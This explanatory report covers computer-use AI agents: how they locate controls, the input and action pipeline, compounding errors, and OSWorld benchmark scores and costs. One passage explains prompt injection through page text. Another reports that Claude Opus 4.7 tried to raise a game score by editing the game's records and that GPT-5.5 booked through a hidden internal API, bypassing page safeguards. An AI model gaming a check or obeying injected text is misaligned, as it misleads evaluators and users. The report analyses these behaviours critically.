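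Scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, gets 0.8% when it has to give the position directly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 92.7% for the GPT-6 Astra model without tools, 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Icons are harder than text. Fu and colleagues give separate figures, in per cent, for models that answer directly and for the same models with GUI-Lens:

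| Model | Text, direct | Icons, direct | Text, GUI-Lens | Icons, GUI-Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8 | 63.4 | 94.2 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.8 | 38.9 | 90.6 | 68.9 |
| MiniMax-M3.1 | 57.8 | 26.7 | 88.1 | 63.9 |

A written label often repeats a word from the instruction, while an icon requires the model to know what the symbol means in that program. GUI-Lens narrows but does not close the gap between text and icons. It uses the same underlying model, so its large gains suggest that many of the direct misses came from imprecise positions.

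Small models can do well too. *MHVF* (2026) lists 80.1% for a specialised 8-billion-parameter model that zooms in, compared with 74.8% overall for GPT-5.5 answering directly. But extra training does not always add much. In *BiGrounder* (2026), supervised training on 100,000 examples and reinforcement learning on 10,000 raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score of the general model Qwen3.5-9B only from 65.2% to 65.7%.

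Even with a 92.7% chance of hitting each target, an agent would make ten clicks without a miss only 47% of the time, if misses were independent. But most everyday software has bigger buttons than these professional programs, and an agent that notices a miss can try again.

### The same tasks with different inputs

Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, gave models the 330 tasks of WorkArena's first level, such as ordering items and filtering lists, with up to 15 steps for each. The agents always chose elements by identifier, so the experiment compares what the models read and leaves out their ability to hit a position. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

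| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5 | 56.7 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 45.0 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4 | 27.6 | no image input |

The stronger models did better with HTML, and most of the weaker ones did worse. An analysis of failed actions suggests why. With HTML, the longer input, gpt-oss-20b more often named elements that did not exist. The HTML in this experiment included style information about which elements lie on top of others, and the stronger models made fewer attempts to click covered elements. Enomoto and colleagues think these models used the style information to work out the overlaps.

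Almost all of GPT-5.1's gain with HTML came from filtering lists, sorting them and reading charts. On forms, it did slightly worse with HTML than with the tree. For a task like changing an address, HTML might therefore use about eight times as many tokens without improving the result.

*HealthAdminBench* compares the accessibility tree with screenshots on 135 tasks in simulated hospital and insurance systems. With the same guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 51.9% of the tasks using the tree and 14.8% using screenshots. This gap overstates the value of an ordinary accessibility tree. The agents with the tree had clean test identifiers, which real hospital software rarely exposes, and their tree covered the whole page, so they seldom had to scroll. The paper describes the two groups' actions as the same, but in its list of commands only the agents with the tree can download or upload a file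 with a single command, and many of the tasks involve transferring documents.

The software around the model also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 36.3% of tasks when it ran with Anthropic's own computer-use tools, still using only screenshots and not the tree. That is more than half of the way from 14.8% to 51.9%.

Other comparisons are less clear-cut. *A11y-Compressor* found that an agent using a locally run model succeeded substantially more often with a plain accessibility tree than with screenshots. *OSWorld-Human* found that one agent, Agent S2, generally finished in fewer steps with marked screenshots, except in the presentation program LibreOffice Impress.

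These results favour structured input when a program provides good structure and the model can handle the input's length. They don't show which input works better for Photoshop or for a website with a poor accessibility tree. The experiments on WorkArena and *HealthAdminBench* also used models from before GPT-6 Astra. Newer models locate small controls much better, so the disadvantage of screenshots has probably shrunk.

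### How misreading shows

The most visible error is a click on the wrong control, such as "Cancel" next to "Save". How quickly anyone notices depends on how the agent specifies the control. If it names an element that doesn't exist, the browser software returns an error. But if it clicks the wrong position, the program carries out the neighbouring button's action, and the agent has to recognise the mistake from the next screenshot.

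An agent working from an outdated screenshot may click where a control used to be. The interface can change while the model is working, as when an advertisement loads late and pushes the "Save" button down after the agent has taken the screenshot. Kulikowski and More advise developers to keep interface layouts stable for this reason. The agent's developers can reduce the risk by having it check the screen again just before a click it cannot undo. Switching to the accessibility tree does not fully solve the problem, because the tree can also be out of date.

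Sometimes the agent finds the right control but misses its state. It may not notice that a button is disabled, a box is already ticked, or a dialog is blocking the page. A common sign is that the agent repeats an action that has no effect. The software in *HealthAdminBench* detects such loops and adds a warning to the model's input. A record of earlier screens can also help an agent notice what has changed. In the WorkArena experiment, GPT-5.1's success rate with the tree rose from 55.8% to 58.8% when it also received the previous four observations. Giving it only the changes over the previous nine steps also produced 58.8%, using 13,670 input tokens compared with 39,011 for nine full observations.

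An agent can also mistake text on a page for an instruction, because the model receives any reviews, advertisements and messages from strangers on the page together with the user's request. Writing such text to steer an agent is called prompt injection, and it can make the agent do something the user never asked for. A person watching may not see why, because an agent that reads the DOM also receives text that the page does not display.

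OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, but models have become much harder to mislead. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 resists it better than its predecessor, with some of the largest gains in computer and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the model's system card, where Anthropic publishes its safety tests, gives a 0% success rate for attacks on browser agents across 129 test scenarios. The figure applies to the model running inside Anthropic's own software, and 129 scenarios are too few to rule out rare failures in an agent that reads thousands of pages a day.

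## Acting with mouse and keyboard, and when agents leave them

The model only produces text, so once an agent has found the "Save" button, another program has to turn that text into a click. The agent then has to check whether the click worked. Many agents can also bypass the button and change the address by typing a command or sending a request to the shop's server.

### The available actions

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, lists 17 actions:

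| Action | What the model specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Move the pointer | A position | Hover over "Account" to open its menu |
| Click (left, right, middle, double or triple) | A position and any keys to hold down | Triple-click the old street to select it |
| Drag | A start and an end | Move a slider |
| Press or release the left button (two actions) | Nothing | Draw a curve, with pointer movements in between |
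| Scroll | A direction and a number of wheel clicks | Bring the "Save" button into view |
| Type | Text | Enter "12 Mill Lane" |
| Press a key or key combination | The keys and the number of repeats | Press Tab to reach the next field |
| Hold a key | The key and a duration | Keep an arrow key down in a game |
| Wait | A duration | Let a page load |
| Take a screenshot or zoom in (two actions) | For zooming, a region | Read small print |
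| Report the pointer's position | Nothing | Check where the next click will land |

OpenAI offers nine actions that do much the same things. Neither list has an action for finishing. In Anthropic's system, the model decides when the task is done and ends it by replying without requesting another action. The model also decides in *HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), but it uses an explicit action that ends the task and reports success or failure.

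The list of actions is short, but a click can go anywhere. A screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels has 921,600 positions, and clicking most of them does nothing, which is a serious problem for an agent that learns by trial and error. In *Cracking the Code of Action*, Cherif, Kondrup and colleagues (2025) studied this problem on the small practice pages of MiniWoB++. They divided each page into 1,024 positions and allowed four types of action, which gives 4,096 choices at every step. A large model then wrote short programs that found useful actions on each page, such as clicking a tab or button, and the learning agent could try only those. Early in training, this made the agent learn from practice more than ten times as efficiently. However, the agent can never click a control that its program has missed.

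### How one click reaches the shop

On a Linux desktop, a click on "Save" can travel as follows:

1. The model outputs a structured request with the action's name, left_click, and a position such as (512, 405).
2. The controlling program, which the developer runs, reads the request. It may refuse, for example because the position is off the screen or because the user has to approve the action first. If the model saw a shrunken screenshot, the program also rescales the position.
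3. The program calls an input tool. OpenAI uses xdotool in its Linux example, with a command to move the pointer to the position and click the left button.
4. According to Debian's *XDOTOOL(1)*, the tool sends a button press and, 12 milliseconds later, a release.
5. The browser receives both events from the window system, works out that the "Save" button is at that position and notifies the page of a click.
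6. The shop's page runs the code attached to the button, which sends the new address to the server.

Input at this level works in any program that accepts a mouse, from a browser to a drawing program. But xdotool moves the desktop's own pointer, so a person using the same desktop would interfere with it. It can also send events to one chosen window, even an inactive one, but the window system flags these events and many programs reject them.

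A second method sends the event through the browser. Selenium's *Class DispatchMouseEventCommandSettings* documents a command that delivers a mouse event to a page in Chrome, and Mozilla describes a similar function in Firefox as virtualized device input. The desktop pointer can stay where it is, but the agent cannot click this way in a separate spreadsheet program. Browsers normally let the operating system decide whether two clicks make a double-click, according to *Algorithm for Mouse Click Events*, a draft by Gary Kacmarcik of Google, but Firefox's automation code applies its own limit of 640 milliseconds.

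A script inside the page can skip the mouse and call the "Save" button's click function directly. The call doesn't need a position, so it can press a button that a dialog box is covering. JetBrains' *isTrusted* explains that the browser marks the resulting event as untrusted. Kacmarcik (2014) quotes a rule from the web's event standard that most untrusted events should not trigger a browser's default actions, with an exception for some clicks. An agent can also send the new address straight to the shop's server without clicking anything. Any check that the page itself makes, such as a warning about a missing house number, then doesn't run.

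By definition, a user-like bot acts through inputs that users have. These include mouse and keyboard events sent at system level or through the browser, but not direct calls.

### Acting, waiting and checking

After the click, the controlling program gives the shop time to respond and takes a new screenshot. The model checks it for a sign of success, such as the words "Address updated". If it finds none, it can wait longer, look for an error message or try again.

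Choosing how long to wait is partly guesswork, because any fixed pause is too short for some pages and wastes time on others. When the model asks for a pause, OpenAI's example code waits two seconds. Anthropic suggests waiting half a second after a click for slow applications, and lets the model request a pause of up to 300 seconds.

Checking after every action is slow, because each new screenshot requires another call to the model. Claude therefore often requests several actions at once, such as clicking a field, typing and taking a screenshot. The controlling program runs them in order and stops at the first failure, since later actions depend on earlier ones. It reports which actions succeeded, which one failed and which it skipped. But it can only detect that an action didn't run, so if a click runs normally but hits the wrong field, the program still types the text there.

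This cycle causes several common failures. For example, an agent that acts before a page has loaded may click on empty space or on a control from the previous page. One OpenAI code sample guards against this by rechecking the control's position just before the click and cancelling the click if the control has moved.

Typed text goes to whichever field or window has keyboard focus. If a chat window pops up and takes the focus, the address "12 Mill Lane" ends up in a message to customer service. In one OpenAI example, the controlling program brings the text editor into focus before every action. If the program crashes after pressing Ctrl but before releasing it, the next letters may act as shortcuts, so OpenAI's code releases held keys even when an action fails.

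Agents also repeat steps. A shop may take several seconds to confirm an order, and an agent that sees an unchanged page may click "Place order" again and buy everything twice. Wang and colleagues describe a related failure, feedback blindness, in which a model receives the result of its last action but continues with its old plan. They recommend software that makes the model acknowledge each result before it plans the next action.

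Finally, an agent may report success too early. Anthropic says that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. It suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after each step, state in one sentence whether the step succeeded, and continue only if it did. OpenAI advises developers to check the actual outcome as well as the model's final answer. In one of its exercises, the agent types a note into an editor and saves it, and a separate program then reads the saved file. The exercise does not start if the note is already there, because a file left over from an earlier run could pass the check.

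### Why small error rates add up

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and all of them must succeed. The probability of finishing is

P = pⁿ

At 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 97%, it is about 22%. An agent that seems almost flawless on single clicks can therefore fail most long tasks.

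Checking changes the calculation because a failed step no longer has to end the task. If the agent notices a failure with probability d and can try the step once more, the reliability of each step becomes

p + (1 − p) × d × p

The first term covers success on the first attempt, and the second covers a failure that the agent notices and then corrects. With p = 0.97 and d = 0.9, each step succeeds 99.6% of the time, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 22% to about 83%. If the agent notices only half of its failures, that chance is 46%. The formula assumes that a failed step does no lasting damage and that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. The first assumption is false if the agent has paid the wrong person, and the second is false if it doesn't understand how a date picker works.

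Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Master*, measured something similar while collecting training examples. They chained operations into tasks of different lengths and compared two ways of retrying after a failure. One restarted the task from the beginning. The other saved snapshots of the virtual computer, went back to the last one before the mistake and continued from there. Both had the same retry budget. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

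| Task | Resume from a snapshot | Restart from the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 operations in one application | 95.4 | 74.0 |
| 10 operations in one application | 89.1 | 53.0 |
| 20 operations in one application | 83.7 | 31.5 |
| 20 operations across three applications | 56.9 | 19.3 |
| 20 operations across five applications | 32.8 | 1.9 |

The simple formula fits well for tasks in a single application. From a 74% success rate on five-operation tasks, it predicts 55% for ten operations and 30% for twenty, close to the measured 53.0% and 31.5%. These rates imply that each operation succeeds about 94% of the time with restarts, compared with about 99% with snapshots. The formula fails when tasks involve more applications, because success drops sharply even though the number of operations stays at twenty.

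An agent in real use would gain less from this method. A second model, which could see the results of an automatic check on the task, told the agent what had gone wrong. An agent in a real web shop has no such check and cannot return the shop to an earlier state.

### Dragging, drawing and learning from video

A drag needs a path of correct positions with the button held down, not just one position like a click. OpenAI's code moves the pointer to the first point, presses the button, moves through the remaining points and releases the button. If a movement fails, the code still releases the button, because otherwise every later movement would drag something.

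When a drag is a single action, the model has to choose the whole path before it sees any of the result. A person drawing around a face in a photo watches the line and corrects it continuously. Anthropic provides separate actions for pressing and releasing the button, so an agent can take screenshots partway through a drag, but each correction requires another call to the model. This may be fine for moving a slider, but it is too slow for catching a moving object. Anthropic recommends keyboard shortcuts when Claude has trouble with scrollbars and drop-down lists.

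Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) cites WebGames, a set of small browser challenges, some of which require quick reactions and precise movement. People succeed more than 95% of the time, and the company says models are far behind. It proposes using a large model for planning and a separate, faster one for motor control, which would treat the screen as video. Steelman Labs is developing such a system, and the article includes a demonstration video but no test scores.

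Recordings of people at work seem a natural source of training data for these skills. Yu and colleagues collected software tutorials from YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili, with searches covering more than 650 applications. To find the presenter's actions, their software searched the narration for words such as "click" or "drag" and the video for sudden changes in the picture. Where the two coincided, a large model compared the frames before and after and recorded the probable action, including its position. The researchers then broke the tutorials into reusable operations, combined these into new tasks and had agents carry out the tasks on virtual computers.

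The resulting model, CUA-Master-27B, scored 80.2 on OSWorld Verified, a test of everyday desktop tasks, compared with 54.6 for the model it started from. The tutorials were only one part of the training, so the gain is not due to video alone. The method reduces each video to still images and separate actions, so it can teach an agent which menu to open in an unfamiliar program, but it probably does little to improve the agent's reaction speed or help it draw a steady line.

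### APIs, command lines and WebMCP

Changing an address in an online shop takes many clicks, but only a single API request if the shop offers an API and the agent has permission to use it. A command line comes with the operating system and works across many programs. An agent can use it to rename a thousand files with one command, but not to operate a program that has no commands.

WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets a site offer tools to agents. Developers describe the tools in JavaScript or in the page's HTML. A shop could declare a "change address" tool that takes a street, a town and a postcode, and the agent would fill in these values without finding the form. For a sensitive action such as a purchase, the tool can prompt the user to confirm. Kulikowski and More say that agents interpret such tools faster and more accurately than they operate ordinary controls, but their guide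 gives no measurements. According to the guide, WebMCP is available in Chrome through an origin trial, which lets developers test a feature on live sites before it becomes standard. Agents still have to use the ordinary controls on sites that don't adopt WebMCP.

An agent that writes code can still work through the interface. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra write short scripts instead of requesting clicks one at a time. A script can fill in ten fields in a loop and still use the mouse and keyboard for each one. But the same script could also read the page's DOM, which users don't see.

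### What agents gain from a second interface

Chen and colleagues tested whether an agent does better with a command line as well as the screen. They started from Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small general model, and trained it on about 5,000 recorded runs. Some runs used only the screen, some only commands, and some both. Reinforcement learning on 3,000 tasks followed, with this reward for each run:

R = R_acc + 0.1 × R_CLI

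R_acc rewards completing the task. R_CLI is 1 if the agent completes the task and makes the right choice about using the command line, and 0 otherwise. To determine the right choice for each task, the researchers had agents attempt it 16 times with the screen, 16 with commands and 16 with both, and compared the results. A separate penalty discourages commands that fail to run.

They trained a second version with only the screen, using the same base model and the same reinforcement learning tasks. These are the results on OSWorld, with the average number of steps in brackets:

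| Training | Screen only | Screen and command line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% (31.6) | 18.4% (22.1) |
| Recorded runs | 44.2% (26.3) | 46.0% (19.8) |
| Recorded runs and reinforcement learning | 50.4% (22.1) | 53.6% (14.0) |

Without training, access to the command line cut the agent's success rate by more than half. Four other agents also did worse with it, losing 2.5 to 11.5 percentage points. After training, the command line helped, mainly by saving steps. The final version needed 37% fewer steps than its screen-only counterpart, but its success rate was only 3.2 points higher. The reward for choosing the right interface contributed little to accuracy, and removing it mostly made runs longer.

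The trained agent used commands for 64% of its steps overall. It used them for 84% of steps in tasks about files and system settings, but in Chrome it used the screen for 74% of steps. In one essay-formatting task, it opened a menu with the mouse, set the line spacing with a Python script, closed the menu, and reopened the saved file with another command to check the result.

Yu and colleagues compared three modes of one model, CUA-Master-27B. On WeaveBench, a test of long tasks, it scored 6.6 with only the screen, 11.5 with only the command line and 43.9 with both. On Agents' Last Exam, another difficult test, adding the command line to the screen raised its score from 5.9 to 25.0. Both tests are designed for agents that have both interfaces, so an agent with only one may be unable to finish some tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, where the screen alone is enough, the model scored about as well with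 both interfaces as with only the screen, and needed 43.8% fewer steps.

APIs can fill the same role as the command line. Chen and colleagues list three agents that combine the screen with APIs made for particular applications, and these scored between 43.7% and 48.9% on OSWorld. Their own agent scored 53.6%, but the agents use different underlying models, so this doesn't prove that commands are better. In the controlled comparison in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, an API and a graphical interface gave similar results when both offered the same operations. A mixed agent's advantage may therefore come largely from having operations that one interface lacks or makes tedious.

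### How often agents avoid the interface

Agents that can use both a graphical interface and the command line vary widely in how often they use each. In tests by Chen and colleagues, EvoCUA-32B, a model trained to work on the screen, used the command line for 0.15% of its steps, while the general model Qwen3.5-27B used it for 15%. The existing agent that used it most and the researchers' own agent both used it for about 64%.

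Steelman Labs argues that the strongest models mostly avoid the interface. It gives examples from OSWorld 2.0:

- To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found an internal API and sent the reservation there.
- GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus both bought a train ticket by a similar route.
- GPT-5.5 combined two images with a Python script when the task was to use the image editor GIMP.
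- Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change its score in a game by writing the number 150 directly into the game's records.

The company says agents bypassed most of the tasks in this way, but its article doesn't give a count. The article also cites a breakdown in which reading the screen and carrying out actions make up most of an agent's activity, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents mostly avoid the interface.

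Steelman Labs sees these detours as a sign of weakness. Clicking through a booking form is easy for a person, while finding and using a hidden API is difficult, so an agent that uses the API instead probably can't click reliably. The results on WebGames fit this explanation.

The other interpretation is that agents choose the better tool. People also use keyboard shortcuts and scripts when clicking would take too long. Chen and colleagues' agent became more successful as it learned to use commands, and it did most of its browser work through the screen. CUA-Master-27B could do the OSWorld 2.0 tasks about equally well either way, so for that model the command line mainly saved steps.

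Each explanation is probably right for some tasks. Using a script to edit a hundred spreadsheet cells is sensible however well an agent can click. Reverse-engineering a booking site is harder to justify, though the models in these examples are older than GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at clicking small controls. To find out which explanation applies to a given agent, a developer can take away its other tools and give it tasks that people find easy on the screen. If the agent still succeeds, it can use the interface and is taking shortcuts by choice.

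Bypassing the graphical interface can be the wrong way to do a task even when it works. If an agent is supposed to test a booking form, sending data directly to the server leaves the form untested, and editing the score of a game is not a way to play it. A site's internal API may also lack safeguards that the developers put in the page, such as a final confirmation of the price.

### When a mixed agent is still user-like

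Chen and colleagues classify an action by what it does, not how the model requests it. Their agent sends everything through the command line, including its mouse clicks. A command that moves the pointer and clicks "Save" still counts as a screen action because it operates the visible interface, while a command that edits the file directly does not.

The same rule can determine whether a mixed agent is user-like if we apply it to each program separately. Suppose the agent looks up the new address in a local file with a typed command and then types it into the shop's form. It is a user-like bot with respect to the shop, which receives only ordinary input. If it instead sends the address directly to the shop's server, it isn't, even if it reached the account page by clicking.

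The proportion of screen actions is therefore only a rough guide to how user-like an agent is. An agent might click nine times to find a hotel and then book the room with one direct request. Nine of its ten actions would be user-like, but the booking would not. How an agent checks its results also matters, because a user-like bot has to perceive the program through its interface. Chen and colleagues' agent used commands for 98.4% of its verification steps, so it often worked like a user and then inspected the outcome in a way that most users wouldn't.

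## Measuring how well an agent uses a computer

Several results in the previous sections came from OSWorld, a widely used test of agents on desktop software. OSWorld has changed a great deal since 2024, and a score on one version is a poor guide to performance on another. To interpret a score such as 78%, readers also need to know how the test counted half-finished tasks.

### How a test run works

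The project's site, *OSWorld*, describes a test on real operating systems with automatic checks of the outcome. A run goes as follows:

1. The test software starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer, in a fixed state with certain files and programs open.
2. The agent receives an instruction in ordinary language.
3. The agent works until it declares the task finished or reaches a step limit.
4. A script inspects the resulting files or settings and decides whether the agent succeeded.

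One task starts with an open presentation and the instruction "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please", as quoted in Epoch AI's *OSWorld*. Suppose the presentation has five slides. A script could check the saved file for the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5. An agent that didn't save the file would fail, even though the slides looked right on screen. An agent that duplicated each slide separately would produce 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5. Many users would accept that result, but a script that checks only for the first order would reject it.

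Scripts can also accept wrong answers. If the task is to find the shortest walking route and the script checks only the places along the way, a driving route passes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the test, found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks.

### From two-minute tasks to long workflows

The first version of the OSWorld benchmark had 369 tasks. The best model in 2024 completed 12.24% of them and people completed 72.36%, according to OSU NLP Group's *OSWorld*, a summary of the benchmark's paper. Most tasks needed fewer than ten clicks or text entries.

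XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which developed the test, published a repaired version in July 2025, announced in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*. According to systems-analysis.ru, the group corrected tasks, made the checking scripts more robust and updated the applications and websites. By June 2026, leading models scored well above the human figure. The developers' own results, collected by R&D World (2026), included 85.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

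Scoring above the human figure of 72% doesn't make these models better than an experienced user. That figure dates from 2024, before the repairs, and the participants failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Some of those failures may have come from faulty tasks or from programs the participants didn't know.

OSWorld 2.0 followed in June 2026 with 108 longer tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task, compared with about two minutes in the first version. Agents used two or more applications or services in about three quarters of the tasks. The researchers built 31 websites, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and Booking.com, because real sites change their layout and block bots.

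In one task, the agent has to submit a travel expense claim. The virtual machine starts with the reimbursement guidelines open, and the agent reads them to find the right account codes and the rules for attachments, then fills in an old-fashioned expenses portal. The receipts and tickets are in the user's e-mail, the charges are in a bank account, and the employee's personal details appear only in an earlier claim. While the agent works, an e-mail arrives that changes what it has to claim. The documents don't resolve one inconsistency in the evidence, so the agent has to ask the user, who is simulated by a language model that is given only certain facts.

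A script checks the result by comparing the portal's final record and the files the agent uploaded with a list of checkpoints, an average of 27 per task. The order of the agent's actions doesn't matter. Agents often submitted the claim with wrong fields or missing documents. Claude Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence but lost the exact daily allowance and attachment details before it submitted.

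Some results, such as whether an e-mail suits its context, can't be checked against a fixed answer, so a language model judges them by answering a list of yes-or-no questions. These judgements make up 11.5% of the total score. The researchers' preferred judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of the checkpoints they compared.

### Partial and strict scores

OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. The partial score for one task is

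partial score = weight of the checkpoints passed / weight of all checkpoints

The strict score, also called binary, is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Suppose an expense claim has 20 equally weighted checkpoints and the agent gets only one account code wrong. Its partial score is 95% and its strict score is 0. An agent that made one such mistake in every task would average 95% on the partial score and 0% on the strict score.

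These are results for leading models, in per cent:

| Model | Version of the test | Partial | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0, June release | 54.8 | 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0, August release with further fixes | 75.4 | 39.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, August release with further fixes | 77.9 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0, August release, offline tasks | 65.7 | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, August release, offline tasks | 72.6 | not given |
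| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline tasks | 79.5 | not given |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.1, offline tasks | 81.5 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1, offline tasks | 83.5 | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1, offline tasks | 87.2 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline tasks | 89.3 | not given |

The Opus 4.8 result comes from Yuan and colleagues. The 2.0 results for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and those for Sol and Astra come from OpenAI. All the 2.1 results come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

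The Fable 5.1 figures are averages over five runs. Anthropic used the benchmark authors' August tasks with their later corrections, and added fixes to the setup and checking scripts that it had reported to the authors. OpenAI describes this as a run with modified tasks and grading. For its own comparison, OpenAI used Opus 5's result under the official settings, a partial score of 70.2% on the tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic's figure for the same model is 75.4% on the full set. The modifications may have raised Anthropic's figure, but the two figures also cover different sets of tasks. Anthropic's run was also at a disadvantage because Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where its safety filters intervened.

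The strict score is the share of delegated jobs that come back needing no correction. Out of ten jobs like these, Fable 5.1 would get about four entirely right. The other six would contain at least one error or omission, and the user wouldn't know which ones without checking. The two scores imply that its failed jobs still passed about 62% of their checkpoints on average, because (77.9 − 41.7) / (100 − 41.7) = 0.62.

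The value of that partial progress depends on the job. A report with most of the right figures can be a useful draft. An expense claim with the wrong account code may be worse than no claim, because someone has to notice the mistake and withdraw the claim.

Fable 5.2 probably has a higher strict score than Fable 5.1, since it scored 5.8 points higher on the same version of the test. But part of the apparent progress since the summer comes from changes to the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 6.9 points higher on version 2.1 than on version 2.0, with offline tasks both times.

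### Time and cost

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol takes roughly 75. These times come from a simulation of how long the models' responses would take. Forty minutes is less than half of the 1.6 hours that a skilled person needs, although the human figure is a median for all 108 tasks and OpenAI used only the offline ones. The agent's time also includes attempts that fail, and it leaves out the time a person then spends checking the work and perhaps repairing it.

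*OSWorld-Human* found in 2025 that agents took tens of minutes to do tasks that people finish in a few minutes. Most of the delay came from calls to the model to plan and to review its actions. Agents that request several actions at once need fewer of these calls. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 made 482 tool calls per task in only 103 rounds of looking and acting.

Yuan and colleagues also reported what each attempt cost. Dividing that cost by the strict success rate gives a rough price for one correct job:

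| Agent | Cost per attempt | Strict score | Cost per correct job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | 18.2% | $185 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 |

MiniMax M3 looks like a bargain only if checking its work is free. It needs about 22 attempts for each correct job, and someone has to find the attempt that worked. For most office tasks, that checking would cost far more than the model does.

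Prices have since fallen. The software company Simular reports that its agent Sai costs $15.70 per task and has a strict score of 28.25%, according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks such results. That is about $56 per correctly completed task. Simular sells the agent and helped develop the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### The dispute over whether computer use is solved

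The case that computer use is nearly solved rests on OSWorld-Verified, where the best models score about 85%, and on the newest partial scores. The companies that publish these figures also sell the models. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as "the world's best computer use model" and says it handles the most demanding professional work. A model can be better than its competitors and still fail many tasks.

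Yuan and colleagues argue that high scores on short tasks overstate progress. In their June tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. GPT-5.5 did about as well with a limit of 150 steps as with 500. Agents could click and write code well enough, but they dropped requirements, missed messages that arrived during the work and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

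Task length was only part of the difficulty. Agents struggled with 44% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, averaging a partial score below 30% on them. In one hotel-booking task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent clicks after it has already moved.

The researchers have a stake in these findings, because a benchmark is most useful while agents still fail it. Their advisers also include people at Simular and Alibaba's Qwen team, which both develop agents. On 3 September, Snorkel AI, the project's data partner, published *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an account of a talk by the lead author. Its headline gives the failure rate as "four out of five" tasks, based on Opus 4.8's score of 20.6% in June. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a score of 41.7% for Fable 5.1. Even allowing for the modified run, "three out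 of five" would have been more accurate.

Steelman Labs argues that computer use is far from solved. It has a commercial interest in that claim because it is building a faster system for controlling the mouse. Its point about quick, precise movement still stands, because only six of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 involve a screen that changes between when the agent looks and when it acts, so an agent could fail all six and still score 94%.

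According to Epoch AI, which has no agent to sell, a near-perfect score on OSWorld, the older test, would mean only that a model can do simple, realistic tasks on Linux. By that standard, short tasks in common programs are largely solved, but work that takes a person hours is not, at least if nobody checks the result. The evidence on longer work is getting old, though, because the detailed study of failures covers models that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra have since outperformed by a wide margin.

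### Questions a score leaves open

An average score doesn't show whether an agent succeeds at the same tasks every time. A strict score of 41.7% could mean that Fable 5.1 always completes the same 45 of the 108 tasks. It could also mean that the agent has a 41.7% chance of completing any task on each attempt, in which case it would complete a given task five times in a row only 1.3% of the time. Only the first agent would be useful for a recurring task, such as a weekly report that it is known to handle. Many published results come from one attempt per task, so they can't be used to tell these cases apart. For example, the top two entries in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, are single runs.

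Anthropic has measured consistency on Toolathlon, a test in which agents use software through tool calls instead of the screen. Fable 5.1 succeeded at 77.8% of attempts. It completed 73.1% of the tasks in all three attempts and 81.5% in at least one, so its results varied on only about 8% of tasks. If it had had the same 77.8% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have completed about 47% of them all three times. This suggests that a user can learn a lot about which jobs to delegate from a few trial runs. Agents that work through the screen may be less consistent, since a late-loading page or a slightly misplaced click can change the steps that follow.

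Scores are also a poor guide to how well an agent will handle unfamiliar software. OSWorld 2.0 includes specialised programs for engineering, music and medical imaging, but it runs on Linux, and its websites keep the same layout in every run. The researchers have published the tasks and websites, and warn that agents may learn to exploit the sites' quirks. A company with its own ordering system would learn more by testing agents on twenty of its own tasks than by comparing public scores that differ by three points.

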